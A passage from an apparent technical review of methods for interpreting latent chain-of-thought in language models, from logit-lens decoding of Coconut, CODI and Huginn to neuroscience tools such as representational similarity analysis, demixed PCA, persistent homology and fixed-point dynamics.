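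| Model | Arithmetic | ProsQA | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, GPT-2 | 99.3% | 97.7% | 47.1% |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 69.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 53.6% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Written reasoning, Llama | 90.6% | 74.7% | 54.7% |
| Coconut, Llama | 22.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CODI, Llama | 37.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

On the logic puzzles, the latent-reasoning models almost always gave the same answer without any latent thoughts. This counts against Hao and colleagues' explanation for Coconut's 97% on ProsQA, which is that the thoughts keep several search paths open. The model may still search while it reads the question, but it does not need the latent thoughts for that. PrOntoQA may not require search, because a simple rule solves every problem in the set. When the puzzle places something in several categories, the rule picks the category with the most onward links.

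Dilgren and Wiegreffe think Coconut beat models that answer directly because its training included written solutions, which those models never see. Following a design by Cywiński and colleagues, they trained each model to answer in three modes: directly, after written reasoning, and after latent thoughts. The GPT-2 version of Coconut trained this way solved 94.2% of ProsQA both with and without latent thoughts.

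In arithmetic, the same comparison gives mixed results. Latent thoughts raised the accuracy of a three-mode CODI model on GPT-2 from 27.8% to 33.7%, but lowered it on Llama from 36.1% to 33.7%. Cywiński and colleagues had found a gain on Llama, from 36.7% to 41.6%. These differences are all much smaller than the gap of almost 25 points that Shen and colleagues reported between separately trained models. As the table shows, a model trained only to answer after latent thoughts comes to depend on them in arithmetic, but a model also trained to answer directly can learn to depend on them much less.

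### Decoding whole solutions

Because the logic puzzles didn't require latent thoughts, Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to decode solutions only for arithmetic problems. In one problem, Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. In Coconut on GPT-2, the lens gives 3 and 10 among the top tokens at the first latent thought, and 30 ranks first at the second. 5 and 8 appear at the fourth, and 40 ranks first at the fifth. The model correctly answers 70.

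An automatic search looked for this pattern in every problem, counting a solution as found if each intermediate result appeared in the top ten tokens at some position and the numbers needed to calculate it appeared at earlier positions. Among problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, the search found the reference solution in 54%. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and also letting the numbers in the question count as inputs raised it to 93%. With both allowances, the other three models scored between 65% and 71%, but they scored only 8% to 17% when the numbers in the question didn't count. The latent states of these three models usually contain the intermediate results in readable form, but not the numbers taken from the question.

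A search like this could succeed by luck because it has ten tokens to choose from at every position. As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for solutions to other problems of the same length, and even the best of five such solutions turned up only 2% to 8% of the time. This control is somewhat too easy. A solution borrowed from another problem mostly uses numbers that are not in this question, so letting the search use the question's numbers hardly helps it find that solution. Wrong solutions made from the question's own numbers would have been a harder test.

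When the models answered wrongly, the search still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. One problem asks how much money Bailey started with if she received $5 a week for 8 weeks and ended up with $100. Coconut on GPT-2 answered 140, apparently because it added the $40 she received instead of subtracting it. The correct answer, 60, was also among the top ten tokens, several places below 140. The list can therefore contain a solution that the model doesn't follow.

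To deal with this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method that doesn't start from a known solution. It takes only the top whole number at each thought, lists the calculations that could have produced it, and tests each by changing the question. In one question, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. In CODI on Llama, the top number at the third latent thought is 17, which could come from 22−5 or from 5+22−10. Changing the 5 to 6 should give 16 under the first formula and 18 under the second, and the lens showed 16. Changing the 10 to 20 should give 7 under the second formula, but the number stayed at 17, so the third thought holds 22−5.

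The method runs three such tests on each step. In Coconut on GPT-2, it found a complete solution for 93% of the correct answers if every step had to pass one test, 84% if it had to pass two, and 67% if it had to pass all three. The strictest figure is the most convincing, since the wrong formula for Ali's medals also passed one test because changing 22 to 23 gives 18 either way. The success rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so a missing solution could be a warning that the answer is wrong. Model size made little difference for CODI, but the share of answers with verifiable solutions was up to 49 percentage points lower for the larger Coconut model than for the smaller one.

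These tests show how a number in a latent thought depends on the question, but not that the answer depends on the latent thought, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe change the question and don't edit the hidden states directly. For CODI on Llama, patching experiments by Cywiński and colleagues do show that the answer depends on the latent thought. These tests of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's also need problems with a few known operations and distinct single-token numbers, and only 460 of the 1,319 test problems qualified.

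Longer solutions are harder to find. In the top-ten search, the success rate fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones with Coconut on GPT-2, and from 85% to 20% with CODI on GPT-2. Some of these failures come from the method. In one problem, the model correctly added three numbers at once instead of computing an intermediate sum first, but this was not on the list of accepted solutions.

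Other failures probably reflect a real change in how the model works. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) gave CODI artificial tasks in which every step has exactly one correct result. They could decode both intermediate values in three-step tasks, and patching confirmed that the model used them, but in tasks with seven or nine steps they could decode only the late ones. Some of the tasks allow shortcuts. In arithmetic modulo 10, for instance, multiplying by 5 always gives 0 or 5, depending only on whether the number was even or odd, so a model can ignore most of what came before. Multiplying by anything except zero loses no information when the modulus is prime, and in those tasks the intermediate values could largely no longer be decoded.

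### Huginn's readings depend on the lens

In a looped model, the intermediate result might show up in an early loop and the final result in a later one. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in Huginn with 16 loops, using small problems such as (9+8)×2. They instructed the model to give the answer immediately.

Huginn offers two ways to translate a state. The ordinary logit lens goes straight to the output layer. The coda lens first sends the state through the coda $C$:

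$$p_{\text{coda}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(C(\mathrm{Norm}(h)))\big)$$

Which lens produces digits depends on the layer. After the fourth and last layer of the loop, the logit lens produced "inc", "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens produced 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 from the same state. After the first layer, the coda lens gave words like "answer" and "clarification", and the logit lens gave mostly digits. If Lu and colleagues had used only the logit lens on the last layer, they might have concluded that Huginn's states contain no arithmetic.

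The coda lens works at the fourth layer because that is the only layer whose output the coda received in training. Lu and colleagues suggest that this output looks unusual because both the coda and the start of the next loop have to use it. It is less clear why the logit lens works at the other three layers, where neither the output layer nor the coda received the state directly.

Lu and colleagues chose 67 problems that Huginn solved and whose intermediate and final results were both single digits, such as 2×3+1. To trace the calculation, they recorded how the intermediate result (6) and the final result (7) ranked among the tokens at each loop. Both rose quickly in the first few loops, with the 7 generally ahead, whereas step-by-step reasoning should bring the 6 up first. Around the sixth loop the two switched order in most examples, and Lu and colleagues don't explain why.

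This result is weak evidence against latent reasoning steps, and a positive result would have been weak evidence for them. The comparison token was "the", but almost all the top tokens under the better-suited lens are numbers, so any digit would outrank "the" whether or not the model had calculated it. A digit that plays no part in the problem would have been a better comparison. The steps could also occur within a single four-layer loop or at positions other than the last one.

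Still, Huginn's performance gives little reason to think that the lens missed an effective chain of reasoning. The model solved only 19% of the small problems. On GSM8k without written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, and using more than 32 loops did not help. With written reasoning, it reached 24.9% under the strict scoring rule.

### Models that describe hidden states

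A list of ten tokens can't express "the model is comparing the two machines". One solution is to train a second language model to describe hidden states in sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) prompts such a model with the number of the layer the states come from, a row of placeholder tokens, and a question in plain English. At the placeholders, the method adds the hidden states under study to the describing model's own states in an early layer. It adds them because replacing the model's own states made those states grow too large during training.

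The training tasks have known answers, such as the words before or after a given state or the instructions the model received. These tasks are hard to transfer to latent thoughts, which have no words before or after them except the question and the answer. A question such as what the third thought means has no known answer to train on.

*Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describes an attempt to train a model to translate the latent thoughts of a one-billion-parameter CODI model into words. The describing model learned to predict the final answer from the latent thoughts, predict how removing a step would affect the answer, and reconstruct the question. Its descriptions were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the CODI model was thinking about, it replied "72", the final answer to the problem. The notes attribute these failures to the training tasks, which all involved the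 final answer. A describing model trained this way learns to get the answer from the latent thoughts, which it can do without learning what any one thought contributes.

### Supervising each thought with a written step

The answer key can also come from training. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, add a second network, the decoder, while the latent-reasoning model is learning. From each latent thought $z_k$ alone, without the question, the decoder has to write out step $k$ of the reference solution. For the bottle problem it would have to produce "10÷5=2" from the first thought and "2×2=4" from the second. The total loss is

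$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_{\text{step}} \sum_{k}\sum_{t} \log p_{\phi}(y_{k,t} \mid z_k, y_{k,<t}) \;-\; \lambda_{\text{lm}} \sum_{t} \log p_{\theta}(a_t \mid x, z_{1:K}, a_{<t})$$

where $y_{k,t}$ is token $t$ of step $k$, $a_t$ is token $t$ of the answer, $p_\phi$ is the decoder and $p_\theta$ is the model itself. The correction from the first term passes through the decoder into the latent thoughts, so each thought has to contain whatever the decoder needs to write its step. In normal use the decoder is unnecessary, but a researcher can keep it to translate the thoughts.

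Wei and colleagues introduced this mainly to make training more stable. When they let Coconut replace five written steps instead of three, training sometimes collapsed and accuracy fell to 12.5%. The latent thoughts became nearly identical, and the average distance between them fell from 28.3 to 4.2. The logit lens showed mostly numbers and hardly any operators such as "+". Wei and colleagues see the missing operators as a symptom of the collapse, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe also rarely found operators in models that worked well.

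Supervising the steps raised Coconut's accuracy on GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above written reasoning at 42.7%. CODI gained less, rising from 42.0% to 42.6% on GPT-2 and from 61.1% to 64.1% on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, where written reasoning reached 71.7%. Latent thoughts can therefore be made readable without lowering accuracy, at least when the reference solutions are good. Later models that handle images as well as text use similar training. *CoLT* (2026) matches each latent thought to an equal stretch of written reasoning, and *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) combines a loss on the answer with one on the written reasoning.

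### Does the description come from the thought or from the reader?

SIM-CoT's decoder has the same architecture as the model it reads, so it can do arithmetic. If the second thought contained only the old machine's rate and the words "twice as fast", the decoder could still write "2×2=4" by doing the multiplication itself. Changing the question, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did, would not reveal this, because the decoder's text would still change correctly. The logit lens is less prone to this problem because its matrix was never fitted to latent thoughts, so it could not have learned to fill in a missing step.

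Larger decoders made SIM-CoT worse. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, CODI scored 52.7% without a decoder and 56.1% with one of the same size, but 50.4% with a three-billion-parameter decoder and 50.0% with an eight-billion-parameter one. Wei and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the two networks' internal representations. A stronger decoder may also be able to decode vaguer latent thoughts, in which case training would do less to make them precise.

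A thought may contain "2×2=4" without the model using it to get the 4. The step loss rewards the model for making the equation available to the decoder, and the answer loss rewards it for getting 24, but neither requires the model to use the equation to reach the answer. The gain in accuracy makes it plausible that the model uses the supervised content, though extra training on written steps can help in other ways, as it did for the three-mode models on ProsQA.

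Problems the model gets wrong test a description better than problems it gets right. In Bailey's case, a decoder trained on correct solutions might write "100−40=60" even though the model then answers 140. That text would read well but hide the mistake. To be faithful, the decoder would have to write the incorrect sum, but it saw no incorrect sums in training.

All the successes so far also come from models that learned from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the logit lens may fail on models with weaker ties to language, such as those that learn latent reasoning during their original training.

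## What can the arrangement of hidden states reveal?

Even when a hidden state doesn't translate into sensible words, we can measure its distance from other hidden states, and those distances depend on what the states have in common. Neuroscientists rely on such distances because neurons have no output layer that turns their activity into words. They treat the activity of $N$ neurons at one moment as a point in $N$-dimensional space, then look for patterns in where the points lie. A hidden state of 2,048 numbers is likewise a point in 2,048-dimensional space.

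### Distances between problems

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to compare brain recordings with computer models, but nobody knows which unit of a model corresponds to which neuron. They proposed comparing distances. The researcher shows both systems the same stimuli, records a vector for each stimulus, and calculates the distance between every pair of vectors within each system. The resulting dissimilarity matrix has one row and one column per stimulus, regardless of how many neurons were recorded. According to the review *Representational maps in the brain* (2024), Kriegeskorte and coworkers later used such matrices to compare how humans and monkeys respond to pictures of objects, using brain scans from the humans and single-neuron recordings from the monkeys.

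The method also avoids the problem of meaningless coordinates, because rotating the hidden states leaves every distance unchanged. Researchers can compute the matrix without labels, but they need labels to interpret it, because they have to state which distances a hypothesis predicts and compare them with the measured ones. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes this process.

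Take four arithmetic problems:

| | Problem | Intermediate sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3+4)×2 | 7 | 14 |
| B | (5+2)×3 | 7 | 21 |
| C | (9+5)×1 | 14 | 14 |
| D | (10+11)×1 | 21 | 21 |

Suppose a researcher runs a looped model on each problem and saves the hidden state at the last position after the fifth loop. If the state stores the intermediate sum, A and B should lie close together. If it stores the answer, A should lie close to C, and B close to D. Taking the difference between two numbers as the predicted distance gives these matrices, with rows and columns in the order A to D:

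$$D_{\text{sum}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 7 & 14 \\ 0 & 0 & 7 & 14 \\ 7 & 7 & 0 & 7 \\ 14 & 14 & 7 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D_{\text{answer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 7 & 0 & 7 \\ 7 & 0 & 7 & 0 \\ 0 & 7 & 0 & 7 \\ 7 & 0 & 7 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Measured distances would be less tidy, such as 1.1 between A and B, 5.0 between A and C, 9.2 between A and D, 4.8 between B and C, 9.0 between B and D, and 5.3 between C and D. Researchers traditionally measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, so the scale of the hidden states doesn't matter. Here the correlation is 0.93 for the intermediate sum and −0.21 for the answer. The researcher can now label the state with a task variable, the intermediate sum, without looking at any tokens.

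However, a state that held only a copy of the first number in the question (3, 5, 9 or 10) would also appear to match the sum better than the answer. It would correlate at 0.65 with the sum matrix and −0.41 with the answer matrix, because the four problems with larger sums tend to start with larger numbers. Such a state would place C and D closest together, so a researcher who thought of this alternative could detect it by adding a third predicted matrix for the first number.

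Four problems are also too few for a significance test. The usual test shuffles the problem labels and counts how often the shuffled labels fit at least as well as the real ones. Four labels have 24 possible orders, and swapping A with B leaves the sum matrix unchanged, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/24, or about 0.08. With a few dozen problems, this limit no longer matters.

The predictions also assume that the model arranges numbers along a line. If it stored each sum as a separate category, with 7 no nearer to 14 than to 21, A and B would still lie together but all the other distances would be equal.

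### Separating what the states contain

Distances between hidden states reflect everything the states encode. If they encode the sum weakly and the length of the question strongly, the distance matrix will mostly show differences in length. One way to separate the two is to look for particular directions in the space.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the points vary most. Its input is a table $X$ with one row for each neuron, or each number in the hidden state, and one column for each sample, after subtracting each row's average. A matrix $D$ compresses every column to a few numbers, and its transpose rebuilds the column from them. PCA chooses the $D$ that makes the rebuilding error smallest:

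$$L_{\text{PCA}} = \lVert X - D^\top D X \rVert^2$$

PCA outputs a list of directions, ordered by how much variation each captures, and every sample's position along them. Because PCA doesn't use labels, a direction may mix several quantities.

In *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) analyzed 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. Each monkey felt two vibrations on its fingertip, three seconds apart, and pressed a button to report which had the higher frequency. The first six principal components captured 69% of the variation in firing rates, but they mixed information about the first vibration, the decision and the passage of time. Older methods that looked for one direction per label captured only 22% to 23% of the variation and still didn't fully separate the labels.

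Demixed PCA uses labels without giving up so much of the variation. For each label $\phi$, such as the frequency of the first vibration, the researcher averages the data over everything else to get a table $X_\phi$ that varies only with that label and with time. The method then looks for two matrices per label:

$$L_{\text{dPCA}} = \sum_{\phi} \lVert X_\phi - F_\phi D_\phi X \rVert^2$$

$D_\phi$ extracts information about the label from the full activity, and $F_\phi$ turns it back into a pattern across neurons. In the monkey data, the resulting components captured almost as much variation as those from ordinary PCA, and each depended almost entirely on one label or one combination of labels.

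The labels have to take separate values, and every combination of values has to occur in the data. For arithmetic, a researcher could use the sums 6, 7 and 8 with the multipliers 1, 2 and 3, for nine combinations. The sum and the answer wouldn't work as a pair of labels, because no whole-number multiplier turns a sum of 7 into an answer of 16.

The answer can still show up in such an analysis, though in a confusing form. If a state stores only the answer, along a single direction, the analysis will also find an apparent representation of the sum, because the answers for the sums 6, 7 and 8, averaged over the three multipliers, are 12, 14 and 16. It will find an apparent representation of the multiplier in the same way, and an interaction between the two. All three lie along the same direction, and Kobak and colleagues note that no linear method can separate labels whose main directions coincide.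 This overlap would still distinguish the state from one that stored the sum and the multiplier separately, which would give two directions and no interaction. Kobak and colleagues met a related case in a visual memory task, where strong interaction components carried the position of the second stimulus, which the first position and the decision together determined.

In all four of their datasets, between 65% and 90% of the variation that wasn't noise depended only on time, not on the condition. Something similar may well be true of looped models. If every problem moves the state in much the same way from loop 1 to loop 32, ordinary PCA will mostly show which loop a state comes from. Demixed PCA also needed at least about 100 neurons to work well on these datasets, but this limitation matters less for language models, since even GPT-2's hidden states have 768 numbers.

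### Learning a map from labels or from time

PCA and its demixed version are linear, so they can't unroll a curved arrangement. CEBRA, which Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2023) introduced in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*, trains a neural network to map each recording to a point in a space with few dimensions. The training compares samples. For a reference sample $x$, CEBRA draws one positive sample $y_+$, which should end up nearby, and many negative samples $y_1, \dots, y_n$, which should not. The network minimises the average of

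$$-\psi(x, y_+) + \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\psi(x, y_i)}$$

where $\psi$ measures how similar two samples are after the mapping.

The choice of positive samples determines what the map shows. A positive sample might be another moment when the rat was in almost the same place or, if there are no labels, a moment close in time. A hybrid version uses both. Schneider and colleagues tested all three on recordings from the hippocampus, the part of the brain with place cells, as rats ran back and forth on a track 1.6 metres long. A map guided by position and running direction let them estimate the rat's position with a median error of 5.8 cm, compared with 44.7 cm when they shuffled the labels. The map based on time alone closely resembled the map based on position, which suggests that the neurons mainly represented position.

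For a looped model, the labels could be intermediate sums, and neighbouring loops could replace neighbouring moments. The label-guided version then has the same weakness as a flexible probe. If a state holds only the 3 and the 4, the network can learn to add them itself. Shuffling the labels doesn't detect this, because it also breaks the link between the sum and the numbers in the question. The time-based version avoids that mistake, but it trains the network to place neighbouring loops close together, so a smooth path on the map is not evidence of orderly reasoning.

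*Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (Kong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) classes CEBRA with methods that judge a representation by how well it aligns with behaviour. Such methods can miss anything the chosen labels don't cover.

### A torus in the rat brain

Persistent homology detects holes in the arrangement of points. For example, if twelve points are placed like the numbers on a clock face, with a small ball around each one, the balls form twelve separate pieces. As the balls grow, they join into a ring with a hole in the middle, and eventually they fill the hole. A hole that lasts over a wide range of ball sizes probably reflects the overall shape, while one that closes quickly is probably an accident of where the points fell. The method needs only the distances between points, so it works without labels. Its output, called a barcode, has a bar for each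 piece and each hole, and the length of the bar is the range of ball sizes over which that piece or hole lasts.

The surface of a ring doughnut, called a torus, gives four long bars: one for the single connected piece, two for the loops around the ring and around the tube, and one for the hollow space inside the tube.

In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in the brains of rats. Unlike a place cell, a grid cell fires at many places, arranged in a regular hexagonal grid across the floor. Grid cells come in modules whose cells share the same spacing. Gardner and colleagues recorded 7,671 cells in three rats and identified six modules, with 65 to 149 suitable grid cells in each. They reduced each module's activity to six principal components and calculated the barcode. While the rats searched for food in a square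 box, all six modules had four long bars of the right kinds, which were longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

The barcode alone wouldn't have shown what the torus was for. Gardner and colleagues could interpret it because they knew several other things:

- Cameras tracked the rat, so they could check that the activity moved smoothly over the torus as the rat moved through the box.
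- The hexagonal pattern explains the shape. When the rat has moved one full spacing in one direction, the module's activity is back where it started, and the same holds for a second direction. Joining the opposite edges of a flat tile in this way gives a torus.
- Theorists had already predicted a torus, from models in which the connections between grid cells restrict their joint activity to a limited set of patterns.

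Gardner and colleagues also used the rat's position to choose the cells. They picked out grid cells, which were between 8% and 26% of the cells in each recording, by how their firing repeated across the floor.

The theory also predicted that the torus should persist when the rat receives no information about its position. The torus appeared in five of the six modules during rapid-eye-movement sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. Cells active at neighbouring points of the torus while the rat was awake generally stayed neighbours during sleep. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) later reported the same shape in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads held still.

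A language model that works modulo 10 might arrange its states in a ring, since 9 is followed by 0. Persistent homology could detect the ring, but any other quantity that wraps around would also produce one. To find out which quantity the ring represents, the researcher would need to colour the points by a known variable, such as the last digit of the sum, and see whether it changes steadily along the ring. A researcher studying how a model answers a legal question may have no such variable to try.

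### Comparing two networks

Developers often train the same design several times and may want to know whether the resulting networks represent problems in the same way. Comparing hidden states number by number would fail even for the two networks in the earlier rotation example, which behave identically. The two networks' states are 2.8 units apart for one bottle problem and 4 units apart for the other.

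Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, line the networks up first. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ hold the two networks' states for the same inputs, this time with one row per input, after subtracting the average state. The distance between the networks is the angle that remains after the best possible rotation $Q$, where mirror images also count as rotations:

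$$\theta(X_1, X_2) = \min_{Q} \arccos \frac{\langle X_1,\, X_2 Q \rangle}{\lVert X_1 \rVert\, \lVert X_2 \rVert}$$

For the two networks in the example, this angle is zero. The method needs no labels, but both networks have to receive the same inputs. If their states have different numbers of dimensions, the researcher can first make them match with PCA or by padding the smaller states with zeros.

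Other versions replace the rotation with a stricter or looser transformation. The strictest allows only reordering the numbers, and the loosest allows any invertible linear transformation, including stretching. Rotation is a sensible choice for a transformer whose normalisation gains have been folded into the neighbouring weights, because such a model can be rotated without changing what it computes. Allowing stretching would treat a strongly stored sum and a faintly stored one as equivalent, although later layers might respond to them quite differently. Looser versions also need more inputs to give a stable result, because a flexible alignment can fit accidental similarities.

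These distances obey the triangle inequality, so two networks close to a third can't be far from each other. Grouping networks by similarity relies on this property, which older measures don't guarantee. When Williams and colleagues compared 48 regions of the mouse brain using responses to a film, similarity analysis with rank correlations violated the inequality in 14 of 1,128 pairs. With the new distances, anatomically related regions were close together. Among 2,000 image-recognition networks, the distances also helped predict accuracy, even when computed from the first layer.

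Williams and colleagues warn that the geometry of the states may be only loosely related to the algorithm. If two networks arranged their states by intermediate sum in exactly the same way, the distance between the networks at that layer would be zero, even if only one of them later used the sum.

### Structure that comes from simpler causes

An impressive arrangement of hidden states can have an ordinary cause. In the arithmetic example, the larger sums happened to start with larger numbers, so a copied number looked like a calculated one.

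A torus can appear even when the cells are not connected to each other. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, reanalysed the rat data with a score for how closely a barcode matches that of a torus. They found large differences between modules that had all passed the original significance test. Shifting the spikes by a few hundred milliseconds destroyed the torus but hardly affected the hexagonal firing patterns. They then simulated cells that fired independently, each with its own hexagonal pattern, and obtained a clear torus once the firing also followed brain rhythms like those in the recordings. The case for connected networks therefore rests more on the results from sleep than on the torus itself.

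Shuffling doesn't settle such questions, because it usually removes the patterns predicted by the simple explanation as well as those predicted by the interesting one. Gardner and colleagues shifted the spike times at random, which breaks up the timing between cells. The real data showed stronger structure than the shuffled data, so the cells' activity is related in some way, but the relation could still be simple.

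Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, proposed a stricter test that compares a recording with artificial data, called surrogates. They arrange the recording as a block of numbers with axes for neurons, times and experimental conditions, and measure the averages and correlations along each axis. They then generate surrogate blocks that match these measurements on average but are otherwise as random as possible, and run the same analysis on the real block and many surrogates. If the surrogates show the pattern as strongly as the real data, the averages and correlations are enough to explain it.

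For a looped model, the axes would be the numbers in the hidden state, the loops and the problems. A researcher might claim that the direction that stores the sum at loop 5 still stores it at loop 20. Surrogates could show whether to expect this much consistency just because states change slowly and some of their numbers vary together.

However, the test can't support the similarity analysis of the four problems. At a single loop, the correlations between problems determine the distances between them, so surrogates that preserve the correlations also reproduce the distance matrix on average. For the same reason, the test can't support a barcode calculated from those distances. The safeguard for both analyses has to be choosing problems whose sums are unrelated to the first number, the length of the question or anything else the state might copy.

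The neuroscientist Mark Humphries asks more broadly whether methods that reduce the number of dimensions reveal how the brain computes or are just convenient for making sense of complicated recordings. He shows that seemingly harmless choices in the analysis can make either view appear correct.

### Flat pictures of hidden states

Papers often plot hidden states as coloured dots in a plane. Two popular methods for this, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close but may change larger distances.

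A flat drawing of hidden states can't avoid some distortion. Four states that are all equally far apart form a pyramid with a triangular base, and no flat drawing can keep all six distances equal. If a model stored thirty sums as equally distant points, an accurate picture would need 29 dimensions. Williams and colleagues found that two dimensions badly distorted the distances between their networks, while about 20 preserved them well.

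The dispute over how much these distortions matter has been sharpest in genetics, where researchers use the same pictures to sort cells into types. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that the distortions make the pictures counterproductive for exploring data. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that the pictures don't preserve distances but can still correctly show which cells are neighbours and which belong to the same class. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) lists the known faults: the pictures can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, hide differences in density and suggest paths that don't exist.

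These faults could lead researchers to mistake separate clusters for separate reasoning steps, or a curve through the dots for a chain of thought. Gardner and colleagues used UMAP to draw their torus in three dimensions but calculated the barcodes from the six principal components. A researcher who sees clusters of hidden states in a UMAP picture can similarly check whether the states within a cluster are also closer to each other in the original space.

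## What can the movement of hidden states reveal?

Distances between hidden states don't show the order in which a model passes through them. In a looped model or a model with latent thoughts, each state helps produce the next, so a researcher can also study the rule that turns one state into the next. A rule that is repeatedly applied to its own output is called a dynamical system. Studying the rule can explain what no single state can, such as how a network retains a number or why it ignores part of its input. However, most methods for doing this assume that the same rule applies at every step. Looped models meet this condition if the researcher looks at all positions together, but models with latent thoughts don't.

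### Fixed points and their stability

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a single hidden state at each step. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) proposed explaining a trained recurrent network through its fixed points, the hidden states that the update leaves unchanged. The update is usually too complicated to follow everywhere, but close to a fixed point it is nearly linear and therefore easy to analyse.

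To find the fixed points of an update $h_{t+1} = F(h_t)$, the researcher measures how far each state would move:

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h) - h \rVert^2$$

The quantity $q$ is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. Starting from a state the network visited in normal use, an optimiser adjusts $h$ to make $q$ as small as possible. The researcher repeats this from hundreds of other states. Minimising $q$ finds fixed points that repel the state as well as those that attract it, whereas running the network would find only those that attract it.

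The researcher then calculates the matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, at each fixed point $h^*$:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial h_j}(h^*)$$

If a state starts at a small displacement $\delta$ from a fixed point $h^*$, its displacement after one update is about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the update at $h^*$. The eigenvectors of $J$ are the directions that it only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalues are the factors by which it does so. If every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, the displacement shrinks to zero and the fixed point is an attractor. If some are larger than 1, the state moves away in those directions. At a saddle, the state moves toward the fixed point along some directions and away from it along others. If eigenvalues are complex, the displacement rotates.

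For example, a state might be a single number with the update $h \to \tanh(2h)$, where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The fixed points are 0 and about ±0.958. The Jacobian is the slope, which is 2 at 0 and about 0.17 at ±0.958. At each step, a state near 0 roughly doubles its distance from 0, while a state near 0.958 gets about six times closer to 0.958. Starting from 0.1, the state moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94 and 0.95. Starting from −0.1, it takes the same values with a minus sign, so the network stores one bit, the sign of its starting value.

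An input can flip the bit. Suppose the state rests at −0.958 and we add a pulse $u$ for one step, so that the next state is $\tanh(2h + u)$. A pulse of 1.8 moves the state to −0.11, and it then returns to −0.958. A pulse of 2 moves it to 0.08, and it then continues to 0.958. The unstable point at 0 separates the two memories, although the state never settles there.

Not every trajectory ends at a fixed point. With the update $h \to \tanh(-2h)$, the state ends up jumping between 0.958 and −0.958, and minimising $q$ finds only the unstable point at 0. Searching for states that return after two updates finds the cycle too, and researchers have reported orbits of this general kind in looped language models. For trajectories that never repeat, the usual measure is the Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithm of the factor by which a tiny displacement grows at each step:

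$$\lambda = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \ln \frac{\lVert J_{T-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\, \delta \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

Here $J_t$ is the Jacobian at the state reached after $t$ steps. For a run whose state settles at 0.958, the exponent is about −1.8, so small differences between runs shrink toward zero. If the exponent is positive and the state stays within bounds, the system is chaotic.

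Like distances, these quantities don't depend on arbitrary coordinates. Rotating the hidden states changes $J$ into $QJQ^\top$, which has the same eigenvalues.

### How fixed points explain a computation

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits, each of which a pulse could set to +1 or −1. They searched from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. Nobody had designed the way the network switched between memories. As the researchers increased the size of a pulse, the state passed closer and closer to a saddle and finally crossed to the other memory, much as in the one-number example.

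A network of 200 units produced a sine wave whose frequency depended on a constant input. Its fixed points existed only while that input was present, so Sussillo and Barak had to include the input in $F$. They found 51 fixed points, one for each frequency. At each fixed point, the linear rule rotated the state at very nearly the right speed, even though the wave itself ran far from that point.

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, used the method to explain how a network can ignore an input. They showed monkeys a cloud of moving coloured dots and cued them to report either the direction of motion or the colour. In the activity they recorded in the prefrontal cortex, strong motion caused a larger change when it was irrelevant than moderate motion did when it was relevant, yet the irrelevant motion had almost no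 effect on the monkeys' choices. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, that the brain filters out the irrelevant signal before it reaches the prefrontal cortex.

Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task and found two rows of fixed points, one for each cue, which never existed at the same time. Each row was approximately a line attractor, meaning that the state returned to the line after a disturbance but stayed wherever it was along the line. Its position along the line could therefore store a running total of the evidence.

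A version with two numbers shows how the network picks the right evidence. Let the line run along the first number. A motion pulse adds $(1, 1)$ and a colour pulse adds $(1, -1)$, so both push the state equally far along the line. The two cues give different Jacobians:

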